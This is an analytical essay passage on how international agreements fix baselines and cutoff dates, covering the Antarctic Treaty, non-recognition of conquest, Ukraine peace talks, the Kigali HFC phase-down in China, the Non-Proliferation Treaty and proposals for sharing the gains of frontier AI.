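According to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023), seven of the signatories had territorial claims, some overlapping: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Britain, Argentina and Chile all claimed the Antarctic Peninsula. Britain set up bases there during the Second World War, partly to support its claim. In 1946 and 1947 the US Navy sent about 4,700 men to the continent, and one aim was to strengthen a possible American claim. In 1952 Argentine forces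 fired over the heads of a British party trying to land at Hope Bay. Three years later Britain asked the International Court of Justice to settle the dispute, but Argentina and Chile would not accept the court's authority.

Countries preparing for the International Geophysical Year, a research programme of 1957–58, got around their dispute over territorial claims by agreeing informally that their work would not affect any country's claim. All twelve original signatories of the Antarctic Treaty had scientists active in the region during the programme. The treaty made the arrangement binding when it entered into force in 1961, and by 2023 it had 56 parties.

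### Article IV, clause by clause

The first of Article IV's two paragraphs protects the positions countries already held (English text in the Tractatenblad (1965), the Dutch government's treaty gazette). Under clause (a), a country that signs does not give up any claim it has already made. Under clause (b), it does not give up or weaken any "basis of claim", meaning grounds for a later claim, such as its past expeditions. Under clause (c), it does not change its position on whether to recognise other countries' claims.

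Each clause removes a different reason not to sign. Without these clauses, a claimant that let foreign scientists work in its sector without permission might have seemed to abandon its claim. A country that had explored without claiming anything might have seemed to give up its chance to claim territory. A country that recognised no claims might have seemed to accept them by making a treaty with the claimants.

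The second paragraph of Article IV removes the reward for further activity. Nothing done while the treaty is in force can be a basis for asserting, supporting or denying a claim, or can create any right of sovereignty (United Nations, 1961). No one may make a new claim or enlarge an old one during that time. Because the rule covers denying a claim, it also protects the claimants. A station in the Australian sector is not evidence for or against Australia's claim, whether Australia or Russia runs it.

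| Signatories | What they kept | What they gave up while the treaty lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The seven claimants | Their claims, including the overlapping ones | Strengthening or enlarging a claim, and keeping other parties' scientists out |
| The United States and the Soviet Union | Grounds for a future claim, and their refusal to recognise anybody else's | Making that claim, or improving the grounds for it |
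| Belgium, Japan and South Africa | Their own views on other countries' claims | Making a claim |

The two superpowers gave up little under this arrangement. The United States could have claimed the large sector that no one else wanted, but claiming part of Antarctica would probably have weakened its case for access to the rest. The claimants gave up more, because they could no longer control who worked in their sectors. But they would have struggled to keep the superpowers out anyway, and a race to build stations would have favoured the countries with the most ships and aircraft.

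The parties had little reason to fight over the date the rule took effect, because no country's share depended on it. The Antarctic Treaty differs in this respect from the naval ratios and from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose cut-off date determines which countries count as nuclear-weapon states. The drawback is that the parties have never agreed who owns what, and the baseline in Article IV consists of contradictory positions.

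### The critical date

Judges use a comparable device, the critical date, in ordinary territorial disputes. After that date, a party's acts can no longer improve its case. In 2002 the International Court of Justice decided a dispute between Indonesia and Malaysia over Ligitan and Sipadan, two small islands off Borneo. The court found that the dispute had taken shape in 1969. It would not consider later acts unless they were a normal continuation of earlier ones and were not meant to improve the party's legal position. The tourist trade that later grew up on Sipadan therefore did not count. Malaysia won because of older acts, such as the British colonial authorities' regulation of turtle egg collection.

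Parties can dispute the date itself. When Britain and France went to the court over the Minquiers and Ecrehos, groups of islets between Jersey and the French coast, France proposed a critical date in 1839 and Britain one in 1950. Each government argued for the date that suited its evidence, as the naval powers did when they chose between counting finished and unfinished ships. In its 1953 judgment the court found that the dispute over sovereignty had not arisen until the 1880s. It was also willing to consider later acts that a party had not undertaken to improve its position.

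Article IV avoids that argument because the parties fixed the rule before any court had to choose a date. It is also stricter, since even the routine continuation of earlier work cannot support a claim. Its weak point is the phrase "while the present Treaty is in force". Read literally, this means that acts from the treaty period cannot support a claim even if the treaty later ends. A country that had left the treaty might argue otherwise, and a government that thinks this could happen has a reason to keep its stations open.

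### Where the rivalry went

Countries continued to choose station sites partly for political reasons. The United States has kept open its station at the South Pole, which predates the treaty and stands where the sectors of six claimants meet. The Soviet Union spread its stations over several claimed sectors. China has five stations, three of them in the sector that Australia claims, and it opened the newest in 2024 in the sector that New Zealand claims. Argentina and Chile have sent families as well as scientists. The first known birth on the continent was at an Argentine base in 1978, and Chile opened a small village on King George Island in 1984. Under Article IV, none of this can support a claim to territory.

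A station can still bring influence. Under Article IX, a country that joined the treaty later may vote at its decision-making meetings only while it conducts substantial research in Antarctica, such as by setting up a station. The reward for activity has therefore moved from land to votes. Competing for votes is much less harmful, because the stations also produce science. The competition is also open, since all areas and stations are open to inspection at all times under a provision quoted by the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty.

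The bargain has survived a war between two claimants. Britain and Argentina fought in 1982 over the Falkland Islands and South Georgia, which lie north of the treaty area, and both remained in the treaty.

The rivalry over Antarctica also extended to the seabed. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982, a coastal state that wants rights to the seabed more than 200 nautical miles from its shore submits data to a commission of scientists. Claimants had to decide whether to count the coasts of their Antarctic sectors. In 2004 Australia included data for the seabed off its sector but asked the commission not to consider them for the time being, and Norway made a similar request in 2009. New Zealand left Antarctica out and reserved the right to submit data later. Argentina included its sector in 2009, and the commission declined to examine that part.

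The claimants can argue that such a submission is not a new claim, because under the law of the sea a coastal state automatically has rights to its continental shelf. States that recognise no claims reply that Antarctica has no coastal state. The treaty can work without settling this dispute, because Article IV lets a government record its position and lets the others disregard it. The 1991 environmental protocol also bans mining, so governments have little to gain at present from pressing the point.

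### The Stimson note and the UN Charter

The rule against recognising conquest began without the conqueror's agreement. Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931. On 7 January 1932 the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, told Japan and China that the United States would not recognise any situation, treaty or agreement brought about by means that violated the Pact of Paris, the 1928 treaty in which states renounced war as an instrument of policy. The League of Nations adopted the same policy that March. Japan set up the client state of Manchukuo anyway, announced that it would leave the League, and held Manchuria until its defeat in 1945.

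Article 2(4) of the 1945 UN Charter made the underlying prohibition general by committing members not to threaten or use force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. Governments still conquer land, but Aeon's *How it became wrong for nations to conquer others* points out that people rarely defend conquest openly as a legitimate way to acquire territory.

Other states can refuse to recognise a conquest without the conqueror's consent, because they decide whether to accept the new border on their maps and whether their courts and companies will treat the conqueror's title as good. The conqueror still has the land, but non-recognition can make it less valuable. Suppose a region is worth 30 units to a conqueror if other states accept the transfer, but only 18 if they don't, because foreign banks, insurers and buyers stay away. If the war costs 20, conquest earns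 10 with recognition and loses 2 without it.

The conqueror may expect other states to recognise the conquest eventually. If the chance of that is p, the region is worth 18 + 12p to the conqueror, so conquest is worthwhile once p exceeds one in six. Refusing recognition doesn't deter a conqueror that values the land itself at more than 20.

Governments have a mixed record of persisting in their refusal to recognise conquest. The United States refused to recognise the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania from 1940 until they regained independence in 1991, although the collapse of the Soviet Union did far more than American policy to free them. In 2019 the United States recognised Israel's sovereignty over the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967, and in 2020 it recognised Morocco's over Western Sahara. An extract from *Conquest Is Back* on RealClearWorld (2025) argues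 that other powers may be more tempted to wage wars of conquest if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, particularly if other states recognise the transfer.

### Treaties signed under threat

A conqueror can try to get around non-recognition by making the victim sign the land away. Until the twentieth century this usually worked. Lawyers thought a treaty could be set aside if it was obtained by violence against a negotiator, but not if it was obtained by violence against the state. Otherwise a defeated state could have repudiated almost any peace treaty.

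Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties reversed this. It makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of international law in the UN Charter, according to the text reproduced by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO). The drafting conference adopted the convention on 22 May 1969, and it took effect on 27 January 1980, according to the introduction to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969).

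The reference to the Charter means that lawful force, such as self-defence, doesn't void a treaty. Article 75 preserves obligations that an aggressor incurs as a result of lawful measures against it. A treaty imposed by unlawful force stays void even if the victim goes along with it for years. Under the convention, a state that goes along with a treaty can lose the right to challenge it on several other grounds, including fraud, but not on this one.

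Article 52 therefore does part of what Schelling's house buyer tried to do with his bet. A state that cannot validly sign away land under attack has less to offer an attacker. But this also makes it harder for a state to trade land for peace when it would prefer to, and the attacker can keep the land without a signature. The political scientist Dan Altman argued in an earlier article that states usually take territory by seizing it rather than by using threats to extract a cession. If so, Article 52 addresses the less common method.

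The conference also disagreed about whether "force" included economic and political pressure. A group of mostly developing countries proposed an amendment to include it, but did not press it to a vote. The conference instead adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, which condemns such pressure but does not void treaties obtained through it. Partridge (1971), in *Political and Economic Coercion*, examined whether Article 52 nevertheless covered such pressure. Del Negro (2017), in *The validity of treaties concluded under coercion of the state*, still counted the question among the largest unresolved ones in the law of treaties. He found the non-binding texts clear and the binding law uncertain.

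Supporters of the wider reading can point out that a poor country may be as helpless against the loss of its export market as against an invasion. But ordinary bargaining also relies on what each side could withhold, so if refusing to trade counted as coercion, governments could escape many treaties by saying they had negotiated from weakness. The ROSE value has the same problem with the baker, whose power to withhold a loaf looks just like a threat.

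### Has conquest declined?

In 2001, the political scientist Mark Zacher described a "territorial integrity norm" against using force to alter borders. He found that land changed hands in about 80% of territorial wars between 1648 and 1945, compared with about 30% afterwards. He still counted some forty attempts to take territory by force since the Second World War.

Tanisha Fazal, another political scientist, studied the death of whole states. About half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, and many of them were conquered. States caught between rivals were especially vulnerable, and *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* cites Poland, Korea in 1905 and Estonia in 1940 as examples. Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, attributes the drop mainly to the norm against conquest.

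The norm didn't stop powerful states from overthrowing governments. Fazal classes the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, although the United States didn't change either country's borders. A rule that denies title to conquered land may therefore lead a strong state to seek control without annexation. Fazal also notes that Woodrow Wilson could champion territorial integrity more easily because the United States had already finished its own conquests. The rule preserves the reward for earlier conquests, much as the Washington ratios preserved the advantage of ships already built.

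Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, used a more comprehensive list of attempts and found a smaller decline. Attempts to conquer whole states became rare, and he lists only four between 1945 and his study: North Korea's attack on the South, North Vietnam's conquest of the South, Indonesia's annexation of East Timor and Iraq's annexation of Kuwait. But attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier scholars had thought. Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small area, frequently one with few inhabitants and no garrison, and tried to avoid a war.

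Altman concludes that the risk of war is the main restraint on states, and that conquest changed because war declined. If he is right, non-recognition deserves less credit than Zacher and Fazal give it. His 2026 book *Taking Territory* makes a similar case at greater length, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

Refusing to recognise conquest may do little to deter small seizures. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, found that the wealth or ethnic make-up of disputed land largely does not explain why states seize it. They suggest that officers often seize land to get noticed and advance their careers. An officer promoted for a seizure loses little if foreign governments refuse to recognise the new border.

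Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, disputes that the norm against conquest began after 1945. He points to restraint about conquest among nineteenth-century imperial powers, which is hard to explain as a product of the postwar order. There is strong evidence that whole-state conquest became rare, but much weaker evidence that non-recognition caused the change. Nuclear weapons, alliances and trade all changed at about the same time, and the same period cannot be observed without the norm.

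### Which line counts in Ukraine

The negotiations over Russia's war in Ukraine test whether the rule holds when a nuclear power rejects it. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and in September 2022 announced the annexation of four more regions that it did not fully control. The UN General Assembly rejected the second set of annexations by 143 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. By late 2026 Russia held about 19% of Ukraine, according to Infokava's *Zelensky offers a ceasefire along the front line*. Deschide.md's *Manevra prin care Trump vrea să-i împace și pe Putin* (2026) reported that Russia held almost all of the Luhansk region, but that Ukraine still held more than a fifth of Donetsk, including the fortified cities of Sloviansk and Kramatorsk.

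The parties have at least four lines to choose from.

| Line | Who relies on it | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's border of 1991 | Ukraine and most other states, as the legal border | Russia has no title to any of the land it holds |
| The front line | Ukraine and its European allies, as the place to stop fighting | Each side holds what it has, and the legal border stays the same |
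| The outer border of Donetsk and Luhansk, together called the Donbas | Russia, as a minimum | Ukraine leaves more than 5,000 square kilometres that Russia has not captured |
| The border in Russia's constitution | Russia, as its legal border | Ukraine also loses the parts of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia that it still holds |

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, offered on 29 November 2026 to stop at the front line. Yeni Şafak's *Zelenskyy says Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line* reported that he called this a very big compromise and ruled out any formal recognition of the annexations. He argues that Putin might go further if Ukraine gave up land for peace. He also said, in the interview summarised in UNN's *Zelenskyy stated that Ukraine would not give Putin legal recognition* (2026), that the part of the Donbas Ukraine holds contains defensive lines that protect people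 further west.

Russia's government says that a ceasefire would only give Ukraine time to rearm, and that a lasting peace must deal with the "root causes" of the war. Yeni Şafak's *Lavrov says Moscow ready to receive European representatives on Ukraine* describes an article in which the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, lists these causes as the security of Russia's western border, the rights of Russian speakers, and the threat from Ukraine and its backers. He adds that Putin accepted American compromise proposals in Alaska in August 2025 and that European governments then obstructed them. Russia also cites the referendums it held in 2022 in regions under its military occupation, with official majorities of about 98.5% in Luhansk and more than 99% in Donetsk. Ukraine and most other states reject these votes.

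On 12 November 2026 Putin told American envoys that the only line of demarcation was "the state border", and he rejected demilitarised zones between the armies, according to Daily Sabah's *Putin holds firm on Ukraine demands, offers brief cease-fire* (2026). Lavrov had already objected to stopping at the front because neither Ukraine nor Europe would then recognise the land as Russian, according to an interview reported in Verpeta's *Лавров негативно оценил предложение Запада заморозить линию фронта* (2026).

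Lavrov's objection is some evidence that non-recognition matters to Russia, since a government indifferent to title could have accepted the offer and kept the land. But Russia may have refused because it expects to take more by fighting. That explanation looks weaker than it did a year earlier, because Russia's advance slowed during 2026.

American mediators have tried to separate control of land from formal title to it. In early 2026 they worked on a demilitarised zone in the Donbas. According to a Ukrainian official quoted in Adevărul's *Teritorii în schimbul păcii?* (2026), the talks collapsed over which country's flag would fly at the entrance. In November they proposed redrawing the administrative borders of Donetsk and Luhansk so that Russia could claim to have conquered both regions while Ukraine kept its cities. Ukraine refused, as Gândul's *Discuțiile de pace de la Abu Dhabi bat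 pasul pe loc* reported.

The envoys have also suggested NATO membership for Ukraine in return for the Donbas. Russia rejects Ukrainian membership, and in an October poll 61% of Ukrainians categorically opposed withdrawing from the Donbas in exchange for security guarantees, while 35% would reluctantly agree. In UNIAN's *Trump's inner circle has proposed an unexpected deal to Ukraine*, the Ukrainian analyst Serhiy Solodkyi prefers what he calls the German model. Under that model, Ukraine would join NATO within its recognised borders, the alliance would protect only the territory Kyiv controls, and Ukraine would not renounce the rest.

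That arrangement, like Zelenskyy's offer, resembles the first paragraph of Article IV, because nobody would have to give up or recognise a claim. The Antarctic rivals could leave their claims unresolved more easily, since few people lived on the land and no army was fighting for it. If a treaty ceded the Donbas, a later Ukrainian government could argue that it was void under Article 52, because Russia would have obtained it through a war that most governments consider unlawful.

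The European Union's position is that only Ukraine can decide about its territory, European Council president António Costa said on 13 November, according to Ta Nea's *Λαβρόφ* (2026). European governments also want a ceasefire first. Russia also wants NATO forces to return to their 1997 positions, according to a Financial Times report cited in Главред's *Трамп поспішає укласти мир до січня, Путін вимагає Донбас*.

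If a settlement starts from the front line, each side has a reason to move that line before the fighting stops. Ukraine says one operation in northern Donetsk recaptured 277 square kilometres, and Russia has refused to suspend its attacks during talks. The main advantage of a baseline kept by outsiders is that the legal border doesn't move with the armies. But outsiders can decide how much weight to give that border, and President Trump said "I think so" when asked whether Zelenskyy's offer was progress.

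In early December the American envoys met the British, French and German national security advisers in Washington, and one envoy, Steve Witkoff, called the meeting productive (Meduza, *Witkoff and Kushner hold talks with the national security advisers of Britain*, 2026). They hoped to send Moscow a set of peace concepts soon (Vivdych, *US and Europe work on peace concepts for Moscow*, 2026). Russian officials were meanwhile saying that Britain and France could not take part in the negotiations (UNN, *While the Kremlin rejects talks with London and Paris*, 2026), and the sides had set no date for another round.

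## The refrigerant phase-down: a baseline measured after it was announced

In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a family of gases used mainly for cooling. For China and most developing countries, they based the limits on output and use in 2020 to 2022, more than three years in the future. This gave chemical producers an incentive to raise output in those years, much like the incentive an army has before a ceasefire. Nobody makes HFCs to harm a rival, but the case shows how producers may behave when they know in advance which years a settlement will be based on.

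### The formula

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), older refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. HFCs don't damage it, but they trap far more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, already limited HCFCs, and the Kigali Amendment added HFCs. The amendment measures each gas by its warming effect, so a tonne of HFC-134a, used in car air conditioners, counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

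The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the text published by the treaty's UN secretariat, gives this formula for China and most other developing countries:

baseline = average yearly HFCs in 2020–2022 + 65% of the HCFC baseline.

The HCFC baseline is the country's average for 2009 and 2010, so nobody could change it in 2016. The 65% gives countries room to go on replacing HCFCs with HFCs. Each country has separate baselines for production and use, where use is production plus imports minus exports.

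| | Most developed countries | China and most developing countries | Ten hot countries, including India and Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years over which HFCs are averaged | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Share of the HCFC baseline added | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| First limit, as a share of the baseline | 90% from 2019 | 100% from 2024 | 100% from 2028 |
| Final limit | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

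The developed countries' measuring period had already ended when they signed, so nothing they did afterwards could raise their limits.

The Chinese government's plan for 2025 to 2030, *中国履行《关于消耗臭氧层物质的蒙特利尔议定书》国家方案（2025—2030 年）*, gives the country's official baselines as 1,853 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for production and 905 million for use. It doesn't show how much of each figure comes from HFCs and how much from the older HCFCs. It gives the HCFC baselines only in tonnes weighted by ozone damage, 29,100 for production and 18,900 for use.

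If all of China's HCFCs had been HCFC-22, the main refrigerant among them, 29,100 ozone-weighted tonnes would be about 529,000 actual tonnes under the treaty's conversion factors. That amount would have the same warming effect as about 958 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

| Million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | Production | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Official baseline | 1,853 | 905 |
| 65% of the HCFC baseline, if it were all HCFC-22 | 622 | 404 |
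| Average HFCs in 2020–2022, by subtraction | 1,231 | 501 |

China also made HCFC-141b, which has about a fifth of the warming effect for the same damage to ozone, so the true HFC averages are probably higher than those in the last row. On this estimate, at least two-thirds of the production baseline depended on what Chinese plants made during the three years.

### What an extra tonne was worth

If a country makes one extra tonne in each of the three baseline years, its baseline rises by one tonne. It can then make an extra tonne a year from 2024 to 2028, 0.9 tonnes a year to 2034, 0.7 to 2039 and 0.5 to 2044. That adds up to 16.4 tonnes, or about 5.5 for each extra tonne made in the baseline years. After 2044 it can still make an extra 0.2 tonnes a year.

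A firm could therefore profit overall from producing at a loss. In a hypothetical example, a firm loses 2 yuan on each of the three extra tonnes, or 6 yuan in total. Ignoring interest, it recovers the money if the right to make a tonne later is worth more than about 0.37 yuan. The right has value only if the limits make HFCs scarce, which the firm can expect if its rivals' output is limited too.

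This calculation assumes that the firm keeps the allowance its own output earned. If the government had auctioned the national total, a firm's extra output would have raised the total for everybody, so the firm would have had much less reason to produce more. China's draft rules for 2024 instead set each producer's quota for almost every HFC at its own average output in 2020 to 2022, as verified by inspectors (Ministry of Ecology and Environment, *2024 年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）*). Plants that started up after 2022 could get a quota only by taking over another producer's. The ministry released the final plan on 6 November 2023, after the measuring period had ended (Climate Cooperation China, *Quota Allocation Plan for HFC in 2024 released*, 2023).

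Firms had already guessed that past output would count toward their quotas. China had limited HCFC production with quotas since 2013, and the trade journal China Chemical Reporter noted in August 2020 that refrigerant prices had risen sharply under them. A producer that entered 2024 with a large quota could expect a similar price rise.

Governments also announced a cutoff date for support from the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay developing ones to give up these chemicals. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2*, adopted alongside the Amendment, countries whose baselines are measured from 2020 to 2022 can receive funding only for capacity in place before 1 January 2020. The fund can cover profits lost when a plant closes, so a plant finished in 2019 could earn its owner a quota and later, perhaps, a payment for shutting it down.

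### What happened in China

Some producers sped up construction so that their plants would be ready before the measuring period began, according to China Chemical Reporter. In 2019 alone, Chinese firms added capacity to make 80,000 tonnes a year of HFC-32, 60,000 of HFC-125 and 30,000 of HFC-134a. For comparison, China made roughly 400,000 tonnes of the main HFCs in 2015, going by the figures in a report from Energy Foundation China (2019).

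The best evidence about producers' motive comes from China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment, which allocated the quotas. Its note explaining the draft rules, *《2024 年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）》编制说明*, reports that an industry survey found producers had kept HFCs in ample supply during the baseline years to raise their quotas. To avoid worsening the oversupply, the ministry proposed holding back some of the allowance that came from the older chemicals.

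China accepted the Amendment in June 2021, and the limits became binding on it that September, according to UNEP's *China implements HFC import and export licensing system*. It joined in the middle of the period used to measure its baseline, and joining later would not have changed that period.

On 28 December 2021 the ministry then froze new production capacity for five HFCs from 1 January 2022. These made up more than 75% of China's HFC output, according to Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants* (2022). Tad Ferris, a lawyer at an environmental group in Washington, noted that companies could still build plants whose environmental assessments officials had already approved. Existing plants could also raise output in 2022, the last year that counted toward the baseline. The freeze probably prevented some late building, but it also protected firms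 that had built early from new competitors.

HFC output fell after the measuring period ended, roughly as the incentive would suggest. *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft anniversary review by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, reports that production and use in developing countries as a group peaked in 2022 and then fell. It calls this a significant achievement because it came well before these countries had to cut anything. But 2022 was also the last year in which an extra tonne raised the baseline for China and most other developing countries. A fall in 2023 would be expected if producers had been making more than they could profitably sell.

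### Rising demand, the pandemic and prices

Demand for HFCs was growing anyway. In 2016 world use was rising by 10% to 15% a year, according to the same review, and Energy Foundation China put the growth in Chinese output at about 20% a year. China's production quotas for 2026 total 797,845 tonnes, according to CHEAA, the Chinese household appliance association. They are based largely on output in the measuring period and are about twice the output of 2015. Growth of 12% a year would have doubled output by 2021, so ordinary growth could explain the whole increase.

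The race for quotas may still have raised output, since demand may have grown more slowly than 12% after 2019. Chinese car production was already weak that year, and the pandemic followed. The pandemic did reduce use elsewhere. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/16* lists eight countries, including Cuba, Mongolia and Rwanda, that used less in 2020 to 2022 than in the two years before and expected to exceed their baselines in 2024. The treaty's members agreed to wait for 2026 data before examining whether those countries were complying.

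Prices don't settle the question either. A slump could come from a rush to build, because the new plants would flood the market, or from weak demand. Low prices also encourage buyers to use more, which raises a country's baseline for use even if nobody intends it. The ministry's note says prices were relatively stable during the baseline years, which could mean stable at a low level.

The evidence therefore shows that the incentive existed and that some firms acted on it, but it can't show how much of China's baseline resulted from it, because a firm would build the same plant whether it expected more customers or wanted a quota. The 2019 rush is even harder to interpret because the Multilateral Fund's cut-off gave firms another reason to finish by the end of that year.

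The hot countries' measuring period runs to the end of 2026, which gives a second chance to check whether output rises while a baseline is being measured. TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), by the treaty's expert panel, puts their combined baseline at between 254 and 330 million tonnes. A jump in output during the measuring period followed by a drop in 2027 would be hard to explain by demand alone.

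### How much room the baseline left

In 2023 China used 769 million tonnes, or 85% of its baseline, according to *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*, an article by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group. It could therefore have increased its use by almost 18% before reaching the limit. Even after the 10% cut due in 2029, the limit will be about 45 million tonnes above China's 2023 use. EIA argues that the formula gives too much room for growth.

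Some of this room comes from the HCFC share, so it would exist whichever years the treaty measured. Producers also don't seem to have much slack. CHEAA reports that HFC prices rose in 2024 and 2025 and that supply was tight, although the 2026 quotas are about 6,000 tonnes higher than those of 2025. China gives each firm a quota for each gas, so one gas can run short while the country as a whole stays below its limit. The firms that rushed to build had hoped for higher prices like these.

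Fourteen other countries reported using more than their baselines in 2023 or 2024, and 11 of them were more than 25% over, according to the trade publication Refindustry. Some of these overshoots may reflect bad records, since a few countries found errors in their baseline data, according to UNEP's review. But a future measuring period can penalize a country for a bad year as easily as it can reward one for expanding.

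### Why the parties accepted a late measuring period

Developing countries probably would not have accepted an earlier baseline period, because their demand was growing. A country whose use grew by 10% a year would use about three times as much in 2024 as in 2012. If it had been given the developed countries' baseline years, a freeze in 2024 would have required it to cut its use by two-thirds at once, and it could have declined to join. China had particular influence in the talks because its plants made about 70% of the world's HFCs. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies says HFCs were a regular subject of meetings between Presidents Obama and Xi in the years before Kigali.

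The hot countries got even later years because some of the substitutes worked less well in high temperatures. The parties could also use the time to set up reporting, since the Protocol had not previously required it for HFCs. From 2033, members must stop trading HFCs with non-members, which penalizes countries that stay out. By mid-2026, 173 of the Protocol's 198 parties had joined.

The parties could have allowed for growth without rewarding extra output by multiplying an average from years before 2016 by an agreed growth rate. Fast-growing countries would have argued that their rate was too low, but no country could have strengthened its claim by building a factory.

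### A date already past

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, set a cutoff date that had already passed. Article IX recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Every other country could join only by promising not to acquire nuclear weapons.

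A country that rushed to test its first bomb in 1968 would not have counted as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. An explosion is also easy to date and hard to exaggerate, unlike three years of factory output. But the cutoff date permanently rewards the countries that armed first, as the Washington ratios did by starting from the fleets of 1921. Each of those countries can also block any change to the rule, because an amendment needs the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

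A cutoff date in the past excludes countries that were close to qualifying. India tested a device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, and Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, has never openly tested one. None of the three has joined the treaty. Each would have to give up its weapons to do so, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991, and each evidently thinks it is better off outside. The participation limit applies here too, because a country that is denied the status of a nuclear-weapon state still keeps its weapons and whatever bargaining power comes with them.

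Outsiders can also weaken the treaty's 1967 cutoff without changing its text. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most exports of nuclear technology, exempted India from its ban on civil nuclear trade with countries that refuse full inspections. India gained a benefit normally reserved for the treaty's members while keeping its weapons. A government that expects a similar exemption has less reason to treat the cutoff as final.

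## Proposals to pace frontier AI or share its gains

Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the limits on refrigerants, most proposals to limit frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) or divide its profits do not specify which years count. They describe what the parties should do but include little on how to measure each party's starting point. A party that expects a deal therefore has to guess what will count, and may be able to improve its position by building more before the deal.

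### A promise made before anyone knows who will profit

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that a firm could earn them only through a breakthrough that transforms the economy. The obligation depends on the size of the profit, so the clause needs no baseline, and a firm with more chips or better models when it signs gets the same terms as any other.

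Firms should find it easiest to promise a share of a windfall early, before anybody knows which firm will earn it. Suppose ten firms are equally likely to be the one that earns a windfall of 1,000 units. A promise to donate 20% then costs each firm 20 units on average. Once the winner is known, the same promise would cost it 200 units and the others nothing, so the winner would refuse to sign.

The clause would do little to discourage arming. In the example with 100 units, where spending 6 raises a side's share by 10, a firm that had promised to donate 20% of its share would keep 8 of the extra 10, so arming would still gain it 2. Arming would leave a firm worse off only if the rate were above 40%, and each firm would then have to donate more than 20 of its 50 units.

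OpenAI once made a similar promise. In 2019 it capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that was to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. In October 2025, with the agreement of the non-profit's board, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26%. A promise made before anyone has won avoids the winner's objection at signing, but it lasts only if the people who later regret it cannot renegotiate it.

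Companies also know much more about their prospects now than they did in 2019. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to the Greek news report *Anthropic* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026). A windfall clause would now take profits from investors who have already paid for them. The Decoder reported that Anthropic said it is willing to pay its "fair share" if AI companies make transformative profits, but people would still have to argue about the size of that share after the profits arrive.

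### Paying other countries to join

Most of the countries that would receive a share of AI's benefits are not competing to build frontier systems. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to help them. Countries with advanced AI could share resources such as computing power and data, give access to finished systems, or pass on part of the money AI earns. Governments need no baseline for any of these if they treat the transfers as development aid and set them by need.

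Benefits offered to get countries to join a treaty are harder to set. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would put AI development above a computing threshold under strict oversight, and suggests sharing benefits to attract states that are not at the forefront. Such a treaty gains more when a country that could build a dangerous system joins than when one that couldn't does. If the benefits reflect that difference, a country can increase its share by starting a programme. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea two nuclear power reactors and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year for freezing its plutonium production. Countries that had never started a weapons programme got no such offer. A treaty could avoid this problem by basing each member's benefits on a formula that uses population or income.

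*International Agreements on AI Safety* also describes a scheme in which an international body would certify states that follow the rules, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The Montreal Protocol uses trade in the same way. The penalty would be heavy for a country that imports its AI but light for one that makes its own chips and models.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies first use AI to gain a clear military lead, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. According to The Decoder, his June 2026 essay describes a similar coalition that would share supply chains while denying them to adversaries. These plans depend on the coalition building its advantage before it offers to share anything, so they rely on the reward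 for building threat capacity.

### Drexler's argument from a much larger total

In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that rivals should care much less about their shares of wealth if AI makes the total vastly larger. Because wealth has diminishing returns, a modest share of a total that grows a thousandfold is an enormous improvement. Holding out for nearly everything adds little and puts the whole gain at risk.

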